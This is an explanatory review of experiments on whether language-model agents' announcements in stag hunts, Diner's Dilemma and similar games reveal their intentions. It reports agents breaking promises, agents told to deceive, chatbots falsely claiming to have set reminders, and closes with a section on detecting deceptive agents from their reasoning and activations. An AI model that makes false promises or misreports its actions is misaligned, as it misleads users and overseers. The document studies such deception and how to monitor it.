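An agent can announce something different from its original plan without lying. Agents announced in turn, so an agent could read several announcements, revise its plan and then truthfully announce the revised one. GPT-5.2 may have done this in Volunteer's Dilemma. About 20% of its announcements differed from its plan, but it carried out more than 90% of those announcements.

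### Honesty and cooperation over ten rounds

Some agents acted as they announced much more often with practice. In Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in each round after that. It had stopped promising to order the cheap dish but still almost always ordered the expensive one, so its payoffs hardly changed.

In Public Goods, both GPT-5.2 and Claude agents went from breaking nearly all their announcements to breaking less than a tenth. GPT-5.2 agents became honest about contributing nothing, and ended up earning about 5 points each, which is what players get when nobody contributes. Claude agents also cooperated more, and their earnings rose from 5 points to about 6. This difference can't be seen from the break rates alone.

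Honest announcements of selfish plans are somewhat surprising in theory, since an agent that plans to order the expensive dish would gain if the others believed it would order the cheap one. After a round in which everyone had lied, though, another lie was unlikely to be believed. People also tend to reveal more than models of self-interested senders predict. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether language models share this tendency.

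Other habits didn't fade. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round of Diner's Dilemma, and in Volunteer's Dilemma the share it broke rose from 10% to about a third. Llama kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Llama agents earned 2.99 points each, almost the full 3 for complete cooperation, while GPT-5.2 agents earned 2. This resembles the odd equilibrium that Demichelis and Weibull described, in which everyone announces hare and hunts stag, except that here each agent could have gained by ordering the expensive dish. The Llama agents didn't seem to notice how well they were cooperating, since they rated their trust in each other at an average of 1.07 out of 5.

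### Groups of different models

Real agents will often deal with agents that run on other models, so Shi and colleagues also placed one or two agents of one model in a group made up mostly of another. They found the strongest exploitation in Diner's Dilemma. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37.

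Shi and colleagues explain that Llama acted as if the other models' announcements were true. When others announced the cheap dish, Llama ordered it too, while Claude and GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish and Llama helped pay for it. Llama lost more when it announced last, after reading all the others' announcements.

The published figures support this explanation only in part. Payoffs in this game add up, so the average payoffs show how often each model ordered each dish. Claude and GPT-5.2 must have ordered the expensive dish almost every time, while Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 52% of rounds with Claude and 31% with GPT-5.2. But Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements in these groups, so they honestly announced the expensive dish the other 86% of the time, whereas GPT-5.2 agents broke 79% of theirs.

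Llama lost more to Claude than to GPT-5.2, mostly by ordering the cheap dish when the others had said they would not. This suggests that false promises were not the main cause of its losses, since they would have made it lose more to GPT-5.2. Llama does seem to have responded to promises, since it was more likely to order the cheap dish when others said they would. But it also tended to cooperate even when others honestly warned that they would not. An agent with that tendency needs to respond better to announcements as much as it needs honest partners.

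Llama didn't always lose. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 points each and the GPT-5.2 agents 1.53. Those averages imply that the GPT-5.2 agents now ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played each other, both promised the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time in the first round. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive dish, and everyone earned 2 points.

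The gaps were much smaller in Public Goods and Weakest Link. In Diner's Dilemma, one agent's cooperation directly reduces the others' bills, and Shi and colleagues expect lasting exploitation mainly in games with this feature. They recommend testing the actual combination of models before deploying it, which seems wise given how much a second Llama agent changed the result.

### Planning before announcing

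In *When Agents Lie*, the agents planned before they announced, and they saw their plans again both when they announced and when they acted. This could also have affected the results, because it resembles acting before announcing, the order in which announcements should in theory be least informative. An agent that sticks to a plan it has already made has no reason to let its announcement change what it does, so Aumann's argument applies. Charness's students hunted stag much less often when senders had to act before writing.

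The protocol may therefore cause some of the commitment breaking it measures. This is an interpretation, since Shi and colleagues didn't vary the order and the agents could still change their plans. The order also can't explain all the results, because defecting is the better choice in Diner's Dilemma whatever the order, and Claude was perfectly honest in Weakest Link despite planning first.

An experiment could test this by having the same models play Weakest Link and Aumann's stag hunt under different conditions. Some agents would write a plan before announcing, some afterwards, and some not at all. Another group would have to commit to their actions before announcing, as Charness's senders did. If order matters for language models as it did for his students, agents that announce first should choose the cooperative action more often and keep more of their promises. Diner's Dilemma could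 serve as a control, because order should make little difference there. Hiding the earlier plan from some agents when they act would also help separate the effect of having made a plan from the effect of being reminded of it.

### Apologies from newer models

The problem persists in newer models. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in prisoner's dilemmas. They told two copies of a model how the previous round had supposedly gone. Each copy could then send a short apology and choose a reason for it, such as repairing trust. After reading each other's messages, both copies chose whether to cooperate.

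An apology often implies that the sender will cooperate from now on, though it isn't quite an announcement. Mistral apologized after the other agent had exploited it, then defected even when the other agent cooperated. Claude apologized even when both agents had cooperated.

In a second experiment, an agent that apologized could also offer to take over some of the other agent's penalty. When only one agent had defected, apologies with such an offer led to mutual cooperation between GPT-5.5 agents and between Gemini agents, but not between Claude agents or between Mistral agents. So offering compensation did not reliably indicate what an agent would do next.

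The design has the same weakness as the assigned announcements, because the agents were apologizing for moves they had never made. Making the offers also carried no penalty in the next round. The experiment therefore shows only that newer models can still use conciliatory language without cooperating.

### Announcements that fail without a lie

An agent may also announce an action it cannot take. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that promises to remind a user tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes. They call this an empty commitment. The agent needn't intend to deceive, and its payoffs are irrelevant, because it couldn't keep the promise whatever it wanted.

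An agent with a scheduling tool may promise a reminder but never call the tool, or it may report that it has set the reminder when it hasn't. Both failures leave the listener falsely believing that a reminder will come.

Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests to do something later, such as send a reminder, call back or remember something for next time. In the simplest setup, the models had no tools and no information about whether they would run again. In that setup, four small open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, failed in 45.9% of their responses. They made a promise they could not keep in 37.2% of responses and claimed to have done something they had not done in 8.7%. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. Its failure rate was lower mostly because it explained what it could not do instead of making a promise.

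These rates depend on the choice of requests and on the automatic checker. About half of the requests came from templates the researchers wrote, and the small models failed on those about twice as often as on requests from a collection of voice commands. The checker also raised some false alarms, but after correcting for these, Tang and colleagues still put the small models' failure rate at 31.5% or more. GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own responses, so its low rate deserves some caution.

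The promises in this study went to users, but agents can make the same mistake with each other. A haulier's agent might announce "I will commit" when it lacks permission to book the trucks or isn't scheduled to run before the deadline. Tests of its incentives would not reveal the problem, because they assume the agent can carry out either action. In Aumann's stag hunt, with a threshold of 7/8, the receiver should ignore the announcement if more than one sender in eight were unable to follow through, even if all senders were sincere.

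Unlike a plan to defect, this kind of failure can be detected when the agent speaks, by comparing its promise with its tools and its schedule. Tang and colleagues tried several remedies on the small models:

- Telling the models what they could and couldn't do reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools. It made no difference when they had a scheduler.
- Instructing them to call the right tool or decline reduced failures by 40.6 percentage points without tools and 4.4 points with a scheduler. But with a scheduler, the share of feasible requests they refused rose by 8.8 points.
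- Checking each reply and having the model rewrite faulty ones reduced failures by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 points with a scheduler. Refusals of feasible requests rose by only 0.8 points with the scheduler.

The rewriting makes a reply more honest but doesn't make the agent more capable. If an agent promised a reminder and forgot to schedule it, the user learns that no reminder is coming, but still doesn't get one. A similar correction could be enough to keep another agent from making a costly mistake when it decides whether to commit its trucks.

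An agent can also abandon a promise because it misunderstands who may release it from that promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) examines group chats in which someone tells an agent that it no longer has to do what it promised. Smaller models tended to keep a promise even after the person they had made it to released them. Larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped their promises when anyone in the chat told them to. Nearly all the models also took a promise up again when a bystander told them to. A haulier's agent that lets anyone release it from a promise could sincerely announce that it will commit, then hold back because a competitor's agent said the deal was off.

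## AI agents in stag hunts with messages

None of the six games in the previous section reproduces the case that worried Aumann. Weakest Link comes closest, but a player who makes no effort earns 0 whatever the others do, and so gains nothing by promising effort. Other researchers have had language-model agents play stag hunts with messages. Which of their results bear on Aumann's argument depends on whether a hare hunter gained when others hunted stag, and on how high the trust threshold was.

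*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) puts agents in groups of four. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get nothing. A hare hunter always gets 3 points. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses the same payoffs. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) also gives hare hunters a fixed amount, but the hunt succeeds if enough of the group hunts stag.

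Two experiments with pairs of agents do meet Aumann's condition, one in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, by Nunzio Lorè and colleagues, and the other in *When Numbers Start Talking*, by Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026). The table compares all the payoffs with Aumann's.

| Experiment | Successful stag hunt | Failed stag hunt | Hare, if others hunt stag | Hare, if others hunt hare | Threshold |
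|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madmoun and Lahlou; El Mir and colleagues | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Lorè and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Buscemi and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Aumann's stag hunt | 9 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 7/8 |

For the two games played in pairs, the thresholds follow from the usual formula:

- Lorè and colleagues: (1 − 0) / [(5 − 3) + (1 − 0)] = 1/3
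- Buscemi and colleagues: (2 − 0) / [(4 − 3) + (2 − 0)] = 2/3

In the group games, the threshold is the lowest probability of enough others hunting stag that makes it worthwhile to join them. With four players, hunting stag pays an average of 10 times the probability that all three others hunt it. That average must be at least 3, so the probability must be at least 30%. If the others decide independently, each must hunt stag with a probability of about 67%.

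In both group games, as in Cooper and colleagues' experiment on people, a hare hunter earns the same whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by lying. Success in these games doesn't show whether messages would still work if liars could gain. In Lorè and colleagues' game, a liar gains 2 points, but a receiver needs little trust to hunt stag. It should do so even without a message if it thinks the other player has a 35% chance of hunting stag, the rate Charness observed among silent students. In Buscemi and colleagues' game, the same receiver should hunt stag only after a message that stag hunters send at least 3.7 times as often as hare hunters. This game is the closest of these to Aumann's, though his would require a ratio of 13.

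### One word in a group of four

Madmoun and Lahlou used four language models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In some games each agent broadcast a single word of its choice before the hunt, and in others the agents could not communicate. When all four agents ran on different models, cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% with them. When the agents formed two pairs, each running on a single model, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. Over three rounds, agents in these pairs averaged 17.9 points without messages and the maximum of 30 with them.

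The agents quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Some agents first tried "together" or "cooperate", and Madmoun and Lahlou think these words worked less well because they did not name an action.

The messages may not explain all of the rise from no cooperation to near-perfect cooperation, because the agents that could communicate also received different instructions. Before each hunt, they were told to send a word that would help them coordinate with the others, and asked which word would best convince the others to do so. Thinking about how to achieve a joint hunt may make an agent more willing to join one, whatever the others say. To separate the two effects, one could give agents the same instructions but replace the words they receive with random ones.

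Madmoun and Lahlou also report that stronger models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, went from no cooperation to full cooperation when they could talk. However, those models played a public goods game instead of the stag hunt. The experimenters multiplied the pool by four and split it equally among four players. Each player got back every token it put in, so it could contribute without trusting the others.

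When the multiplier was only 1.6, however, contributing reduced the contributor's own earnings. In this case, messages raised contributions by the original four models from 48% to 71% but reduced average earnings from 184 tokens to 128. Players could pay to punish each other, and Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents that signaled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. More cooperation after a message is therefore a poor measure of whether the message helped.

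El Mir and colleagues repeated the four-player hunt with the same four models over five rounds. The agents again nearly always hunted stag in the first round (98% of the time), but this fell to 85% by the fifth. All four hunted stag together in 77% of rounds. One-word messages still worked well, though not as well as in the original experiment.

### An agent that always lies

El Mir and colleagues then replaced one of the four agents with a script that always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare. They call this a Byzantine agent, after a classic computer science problem about reaching agreement when some participants are treacherous. The group can never catch the stag with such an agent present.

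The next table shows how often the remaining agents hunted stag. In the last row, the script still always said "stag" but hunted it half the time.

| Scripted agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One that always lies | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two that always lie | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One that lies half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

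Once an agent knows that one player always hunts hare, it loses 3 points by hunting stag, so the agents that kept hunting stag made a mistake. The fall from 98% to 43% is therefore a sensible response rather than a loss of valuable trust.

Whether agents switched to hare for good after the first betrayal depended largely on the model. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually did and averaged 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama usually didn't and averaged 0.45. Since agents earned points only by hunting hare, these averages imply that Mixtral and DeepSeek hunted stag about 19% of the time, and Qwen and Llama about 85%.

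After four failed hunts, Qwen explained that the repeated cooperative messages might show "a growing trust among the players". It had noticed that one player kept hunting hare, but it gave more weight to the announcements than to past moves. The same thing happened in two-player games, where Qwen faced only the liar. It did not switch permanently to hare in any of 11 such games.

These tendencies can vary with group size, even within one model. In groups of four, GPT-4o hunted only hare after a betrayal in all 27 games in which it could be betrayed, though in some of them it had hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had broken a promise. In groups of five and six, it switched permanently to hare in 10 of 27 games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched permanently to hare in all 17 of its games in groups of four and in 8 of 14 in groups of six.

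When one agent lied half the time, the other three made the opposite error and gave up on stag too often. If they had all kept hunting stag, the hunt would have succeeded half the time and earned them an average of 5 points a round, compared with 3 from hares. Instead, all four agents hunted stag together in only 12% of rounds, and the three honest agents averaged 2.37 points. However, a single honest agent would have been right to persist only if it thought there was at least a 0.6 probability that both other honest agents would persist too.

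El Mir and colleagues say that this part-time liar captured a surplus from the others, because it earned 2.64 points to their 2.37, but the uncertainty around both figures is much larger than the difference. The payoffs also rule out exploitation in the usual sense, since a hare hunter in this game gets 3 points whether or not it fools anyone. Only a script or an agent with goals outside the game would lie here. We can therefore learn from the results how agents respond to sabotage, but not how often self-interested agents would lie.

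The experiment also lacked a comparison with an agent that honestly said "hare" and then hunted it. The group would have failed to catch the stag in that case too, but the others could have seen the failure coming and hunted hares from the start. The lie itself did its damage mainly in the first round, when nearly everyone believed it. After that, the agents were reacting to both the liar's words and its past actions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

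### Telling agents that they can't hear everyone

An agent in a large system may see only some of the messages that others send. El Mir and colleagues tested this in groups without liars. In one arrangement, each agent saw only the messages of its two neighbors in a ring. In another, a central agent saw every message, while the rest saw only the central agent's. Some groups were told about these limits and others weren't. The table shows how often agents hunted stag.

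| Words that agents could see | Limits disclosed | Limits not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 82% | 100% |
| Two neighbors' | 35% | 100% |
| Only the central agent's | 24% | 88% |

Agents that saw only their neighbors' words, without knowing that any were missing, cooperated perfectly. So the loss of information alone can't explain why cooperation collapsed when agents were told about the limits. El Mir and colleagues suggest that the disclosure made agents worry about what the unseen players intended. Agents may also have realized that players who hadn't seen their word had less reason to join the hunt. An announcement to a group works best if each member knows that the others have heard it.

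The prompts also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about the limits. Agents that knew about the limits were also told to consider what unseen players might have said, and were asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompt left out the number of players, so agents had no way to notice that words were missing. The top row of the table suggests that such wording matters, because agents in both columns saw every word and cooperation still differed by 18 percentage points.

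It would be risky for a developer to conclude that agents are better off not knowing which messages they are missing, because an agent that thinks it has heard from everyone can't allow for a saboteur among the players it hasn't heard from. A fairer test would give both groups the same prompt apart from one neutral sentence about which messages they can see.

### Small models that alternated between stag and hare

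Lorè and colleagues studied four small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two copies of a model played a ten-round stag hunt without being told its length. In half the games, both copies wrote a short message before each round, and neither received the other's message until it had written its own. The researchers ran 100 games for each of six descriptions of the situation, such as a business rivalry or a friendship.

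| Model | Stag, no messages | Stag, with messages | Switched action between rounds, no messages | Switched, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.9% | 92.4% | 93.3% | 10.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 57.2% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 14.7% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 86.5% | 86.2% | 25.1% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.9% | 92.3% | 16.7% | 11.5% |

Messages greatly increased stag hunting by Qwen and Granite, and made no clear difference to Falcon and Gemma. Without messages, most copies of Qwen and Granite alternated, hunting stag in one round and hare in the next (last two columns). This pattern suggests that they hunted stag less often for some reason other than the lack of trust we might infer from the first two columns alone.

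This alternation had little to do with trust, since the same models also alternated in a game where cooperating was the better choice whatever the other player did. Qwen switched between rounds 99.8% of the time in that game. Messages seem to have helped these two models mainly by breaking a repetitive pattern. Falcon and Gemma already hunted stag nearly nine times in ten without messages, as the low threshold suggests they should, so messages could not have raised that rate much.

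To test whether the content of the messages mattered or any text was enough, the researchers took decisions from games with messages and changed only the latest message. They recalculated how likely the model was to choose each action, and from this how likely it was to switch between rounds. In one version, they replaced the partner's message with unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue." In another, they presented the same sentences as coming from the partner. The table shows by how many percentage points each text lowered the switching rate compared with no message. A negative number means the model switched more.

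| Latest text | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text presented as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Content mattered when the text seemed to come from the partner. All four models behaved more steadily after a real message than after the partner had apparently told them that the sky is blue. But Qwen was the only model in which a real message had a clearly larger effect than unrelated text that nobody had sent, and even there the unrelated text had more than half the effect of the real message. The latest message alone had almost no effect on Granite, although messages had greatly changed its behavior over whole games. Earlier messages, or Granite's own, may have mattered more.

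These figures combine the stag hunt with three other games. They also measure steadiness rather than cooperation, so an agent that always hunts hare counts as perfectly steady. The figures are therefore only indirect evidence about why messages increased stag hunting.

In a further test, the researchers inserted one of two standard messages, in which the partner said it would pursue either the mutually beneficial outcome or its own highest score. They also varied whether the partner had just cooperated. In all four models, the message's effect on steadiness depended on the partner's last action. The agents evidently interpreted the message in light of that action, unlike the larger Qwen model that kept believing a partner already shown to have lied.

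This experiment also can't test Aumann's argument for a more basic reason. Lorè and colleagues chose payoffs that give liars a reason to make false announcements, but the instructions told agents not to reveal which action they would take. Agents could send friendly or encouraging messages, but they were not allowed to say "I will hunt stag."

### Agents told to be cooperative or selfish

Buscemi and colleagues let agents write freely in a game with a higher threshold. They tested GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, pairing each model with a copy of itself. Each agent's instructions gave it a cooperative or selfish personality, and neither agent knew the other's. One agent wrote a message, the other read it and replied, and then both chose an action. For each pairing of personalities, each model played 50 single games with messages and 50 without.

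With messages, two cooperative agents hunted stag at least 98% of the time, whichever model they ran on. When one agent was cooperative and the other selfish, messages made stag hunting less common:

- In GPT-4o, it fell from 52% to 35% of all choices.
- In Mistral Large, it fell from about 50% to 27%.
- In DeepSeek-V3, it fell from more than 81% to 37%.

Two selfish copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 hunted stag only 4% of the time when they could exchange messages. Two selfish copies of Mistral Large almost never hunted stag, with or without messages.

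Messages clearly changed play here, contrary to Aumann's argument. GPT-4o's 35% is an average over both agents, so the cooperative ones hunted stag in at most 70% of their games with selfish partners. With cooperative partners, they did so at least 98% of the time. A cooperative agent could not see its partner's personality, and only the partner's message differed between the two situations, so the selfish agents' messages must have revealed their selfishness. The same calculation gives upper limits of 54% for Mistral Large and 74% for DeepSeek-V3.

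The selfish agents were probably so open because every agent was instructed to identify with its assigned character and not to step out of it. In one published exchange, from a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish GPT-4o agent acknowledged that "cooperating would lower collective penalties" but argued that self-preservation came first, and then defected. A shrewder selfish agent would have promised to cooperate. The experiment therefore doesn't show what an agent would say if it only wanted the most points and could choose its own words.

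A pair of agents can earn more by hunting stag less often. If a cooperative agent hunts stag while its partner hunts hare, they earn 3 points combined. If the cooperative agent expects this and hunts hare too, they earn 4. If GPT-4o's selfish agents almost never hunted stag, the pair's combined earnings would have averaged about 3.2 points without messages and 3.3 with them, even though the cooperation rate was a third lower with messages. The cooperative agent would have used the messages to avoid some wasted hunts.

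DeepSeek-V3's pairs did worse with messages, earning at most 5.5 points with them and at least 6.1 without, whatever the exact mix of outcomes. Without messages, the pairs hunted stag more than 81% of the time, so at least 62% of the selfish agents must have hunted stag. Being selfish apparently had little effect on their choices in that case. Writing a message in character may have led them to act in character too, or to expect their partner to do so.

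It's hard to separate the effect of the messages from that of the reminder to stay in character, which agents without messages did not receive. Buscemi and colleagues also ran games in which agents received the same reminder but could send only ten numbers. GPT-4o's mixed pairs hunted stag 35% of the time in these games too, so the reminder could account for much of the drop in that model. DeepSeek-V3 stayed above 81% with numbers, so the reminder alone was not enough to cause its drop, which occurred only when agents could send words.

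The effects changed again when pairs played ten rounds. By the last round, GPT-4o's mixed pairs cooperated more with written messages than without them, the reverse of the result for single games. Cooperation in selfish pairs of Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 4% in single games to 50%, while selfish pairs of DeepSeek-V3 ended at 10%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to cooperate more when the software showed the agents random numbers, so its improvement may not have come from what the agents said. The results depended so strongly on the agents' personalities and the number of rounds that the study doesn't support any general claim that messages help or hurt in stag hunts.

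### What remains untested

Every agent in these experiments could send messages. Nobody seems to have tested one-way messages between language-model agents in a stag hunt, although people in Agranov's experiment coordinated far better with one-way messages than with two-way ones. One-way messages also make the results easier to interpret, because the sender can't be reacting to the receiver's messages.

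Another gap in this research is the order of speaking and acting. The clearest test of Farrell's reply to Aumann is to have the sender act in secret before writing its message, as Charness did. Tirapongprasert and colleagues had agents write after they acted, but the partner read the message only before the next round, too late for the message to affect the response to that action. Shi and colleagues had agents write a plan before announcing, but the agents could still change the plan.

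None of these stag hunts requires as much trust as Aumann's, either. Even Buscemi and colleagues' game requires much less, and agents may behave differently when relying on a promise is riskier.

Most of the models in these stag hunts date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. Two experiments with newer models nearly fill this gap. Liu and colleagues put GPT-5.2 and six other models in groups, usually of two, three or five. Agents chose in turn and could see the reported moves of earlier agents. The software reversed some agents' choices, then reported and carried out the reversed moves, so no agent could announce one move and make another.

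Liu and colleagues found that agents rarely gave up on the stag in groups of five, where the hunt needed three stag hunters to succeed. When the software reversed four of the five choices, the agents' original choices would have led to success in 78% of rounds, but the hunt succeeded in only 12% after the reversals. The agents chose stag somewhat less often as more choices were reversed. They had little time to learn, since games lasted no more than four rounds, but their persistence resembles that of Qwen and Llama in the four-player hunt.

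In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested still newer models in a game with a much higher threshold, although he did not present it as a stag hunt. Each of two agents can either collect an easy reward or accept a penalty to look up a hidden danger in the other's task. After looking it up, the agent can post a warning. If both agents look up the danger and post a warning, each earns 0.55. If neither does, each earns 0.35. If only one does, that agent loses 0.10 and the other earns 0.50.

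If looking up the danger plays the role of stag, the threshold is 0.45 / (0.05 + 0.45), or 0.9. An agent that takes the easy reward also gains 0.15 if the other agent helps it, so the game meets Aumann's condition, with a threshold slightly higher than his. However, the agents choose whether to help before they write anything, and their warnings describe the danger instead of announcing a plan. The game would closely match Aumann's if one agent could say "I will check your task" before either chose.

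Such a test would need care, because models differ greatly in how readily they help without any promise. Malenfant varied the cost of looking up the danger. At a cost of 0.15, a selfish agent no longer gains by helping, even if the other agent helps too. GPT-5.6 Sol still looked up the danger 98.9% of the time at that cost, so a promise could hardly make it more cooperative. Fable 5 looked it up 5.6% of the time. The agents may also have cared about the team's average score, which is how Malenfant scored the game. An agent with that goal would have a threshold of only 0.3 at the original cost and no reason to make a false promise.

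An experimenter would therefore first have to find payoffs at which agents without messages cooperate only some of the time, and check what the agents are trying to maximize. The agents should be free to announce a move, and should not be given a personality that sets how honest they sound. Some receivers should get unrelated text instead of the announcement, so that the experimenter can distinguish trust in the announcement from a reaction to receiving any message at all.

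## Measuring whether messages reveal intent

People who monitor working agents can rarely run such an experiment. They are more likely to have a log of what each agent announced and then did. Suppose a log covers 100 rounds of Aumann's stag hunt, in which an agent hunted stag 50 times and hare the other 50.

| | Hunted stag | Hunted hare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced stag | 49 | 33 | 82 |
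| Announced hare | 1 | 17 | 18 |

A monitor can calculate four figures from this table:

- The agent did what it announced in 66 of the 100 rounds, so its rate of kept announcements is 66%.
- It announced stag in 98% of the rounds in which it hunted stag and in 66% of those in which it hunted hare. The likelihood ratio of "stag" is therefore about 1.5.
- It hunted stag in 49 of the 82 rounds in which it had announced stag, so the probability of stag after that announcement is 60%.
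- The mutual information between its announcements and its actions is 0.15 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, explain the unit with a coin. Before you learn how a fair coin has landed, your uncertainty is 1 bit, and a truthful answer removes all of it. For messages m and actions a, the formula is

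I = sum over all m and a of p(m, a) × log2 [p(m, a) / (p(m) × p(a))]

where p(m, a) is the share of rounds with that message and that action, and p(m) and p(a) are the shares with each one separately. If messages have nothing to do with actions, p(m, a) equals p(m) × p(a), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total.

For the log above, it is easier to work out how much uncertainty remains after each message.

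1. Before any message, stag and hare are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit.
2. After "stag", the odds are about 60 to 40, which leaves 0.97 bits.
3. After "hare", the agent hunts hare 94% of the time, which leaves 0.31 bits.
4. On average, 0.82 × 0.97 + 0.18 × 0.31 = 0.85 bits remain, so the messages remove 0.15.

About 85% of that information comes from the 18 hare announcements. A stag announcement raises the probability of stag only from 50% to 60%, far below the threshold of 7/8. A receiver that trusted it would earn 5.4 points on average, compared with 7.6 from hunting hare.

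### The same score with opposite advice

If a second agent also hunts each animal 50 times, but announces stag in only 17 of its stag rounds and one of its hare rounds, its log is the first agent's with stag and hare swapped. The two agents therefore have the same rate of kept announcements and the same mutual information. But 17 of the second agent's 18 stag announcements (94%) come true, which is above 7/8.

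The next table compares these two invented agents with the senders in two of Charness's experiments, using the counts given earlier.

| Log | Announcements kept | Likelihood ratio of "stag" | Mutual information | Stag after "stag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 66% | 1.5 | 0.15 bits | 60% |
| Second agent | 66% | 17 | 0.15 bits | 94% |
| Charness, three main stag hunts | 93% | 1.6 | 0.09 bits | 94% |
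| Charness, Manchester payoffs | 89% | 1.0 | 0 bits | 89% |

With the Manchester payoffs, the messages carried no information, but hunting stag was still the better choice for receivers because 89% of senders hunted stag. The first agent's messages carried more information than those of either group of Charness's senders, yet that agent is the only sender in the table that a receiver in Aumann's game should not trust.

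A receiver should therefore compare the probability of cooperation after the message with the game's threshold. The other figures help to explain that probability. The likelihood ratio shows how much of it is due to the message rather than to the agent's usual behavior. Mutual information can reveal a pattern that isn't apparent from the rate of kept announcements, such as an agent always doing the opposite of what it announces. As Timme and Lapish point out, mutual information measures how strongly two things are related but doesn't describe the relationship.

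The information's value also depends on the game. In the stag hunt from *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, where the threshold is 1/3, a receiver facing the first agent would hunt stag even without messages and average 2.5 points. If it switched to hare whenever the agent announced hare, it would avoid 17 wasted hunts, miss one stag and average 2.65. In Aumann's game, the receiver should hunt hare whatever this agent announces, so the same 0.15 bits would not raise its average.

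### How long a log needs to be

The second agent's 94% comes from only 18 announcements, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 99%. Even an agent with a perfect record needs about 23 kept promises before we can be reasonably confident that it is above the threshold, because an agent that keeps exactly 7/8 of its promises has just under a 5% chance of keeping 23 in a row.

Choosing agents by their records makes this worse. If 100 agents each keep 80% of their promises, about 11 will keep all of their first ten. An operator who hires only agents with perfect records would hire those 11, although none is reliable enough for Aumann's game.

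Short logs also inflate mutual information, because even unrelated messages and actions will match up slightly by chance. *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making*, a psychology paper, corrects for this by subtracting

(number of messages − 1) × (number of actions − 1) / (2 × number of rounds × ln 2)

With two messages and two actions, this comes to 0.007 bits for 100 rounds and 0.07 bits for ten. The paper also uses a permutation test, which shuffles the pairings many times and checks whether the real figure exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. For the first agent's log, that cut-off would be about 0.03 bits, so the measured 0.15 bits is very unlikely to be due to chance, though it doesn't justify trusting the agent's promises.

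### Deceptive agents and their private reasoning

Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied the Gemma agents described earlier, which played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used mutual information to measure how much a message revealed about the sender's next action beyond what the latest actions already showed. Messages from benevolent agents carried 0.50 bits, and those from neutral agents, which maximized their payoffs, carried 0.49. Messages from agents instructed to deceive carried only 0.02.

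A liar produces a figure near zero only if it says the same thing whatever it plans, though the paper treats such a figure as the mark of any liar. These agents came close to doing that. They promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and 75% of those in which they cooperated, a likelihood ratio of about 0.84, so a promise was, if anything, slight evidence of defection. Even so, the agents broke 84% of their promises, so a partner who knew their record could have predicted most of their moves without reading the messages.

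The researchers then tested whether a monitor could learn more from the agent's private reasoning or from its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. They used 1,261 rounds in which a deceptive agent had promised to cooperate. In 25 of these, the agent had chosen to cooperate, but the software had randomly reversed its choice. The monitor had to distinguish these rounds from the rest, in which the agent had chosen to defect.

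Each method was evaluated by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the method gives a higher score to a random case from one group than to a random case from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words in the agent's private reasoning | 0.50 |
| Words in its message | 0.65 |
| Facts in the prompt, such as past actions | 0.76 |
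| Activations | 1.00 |

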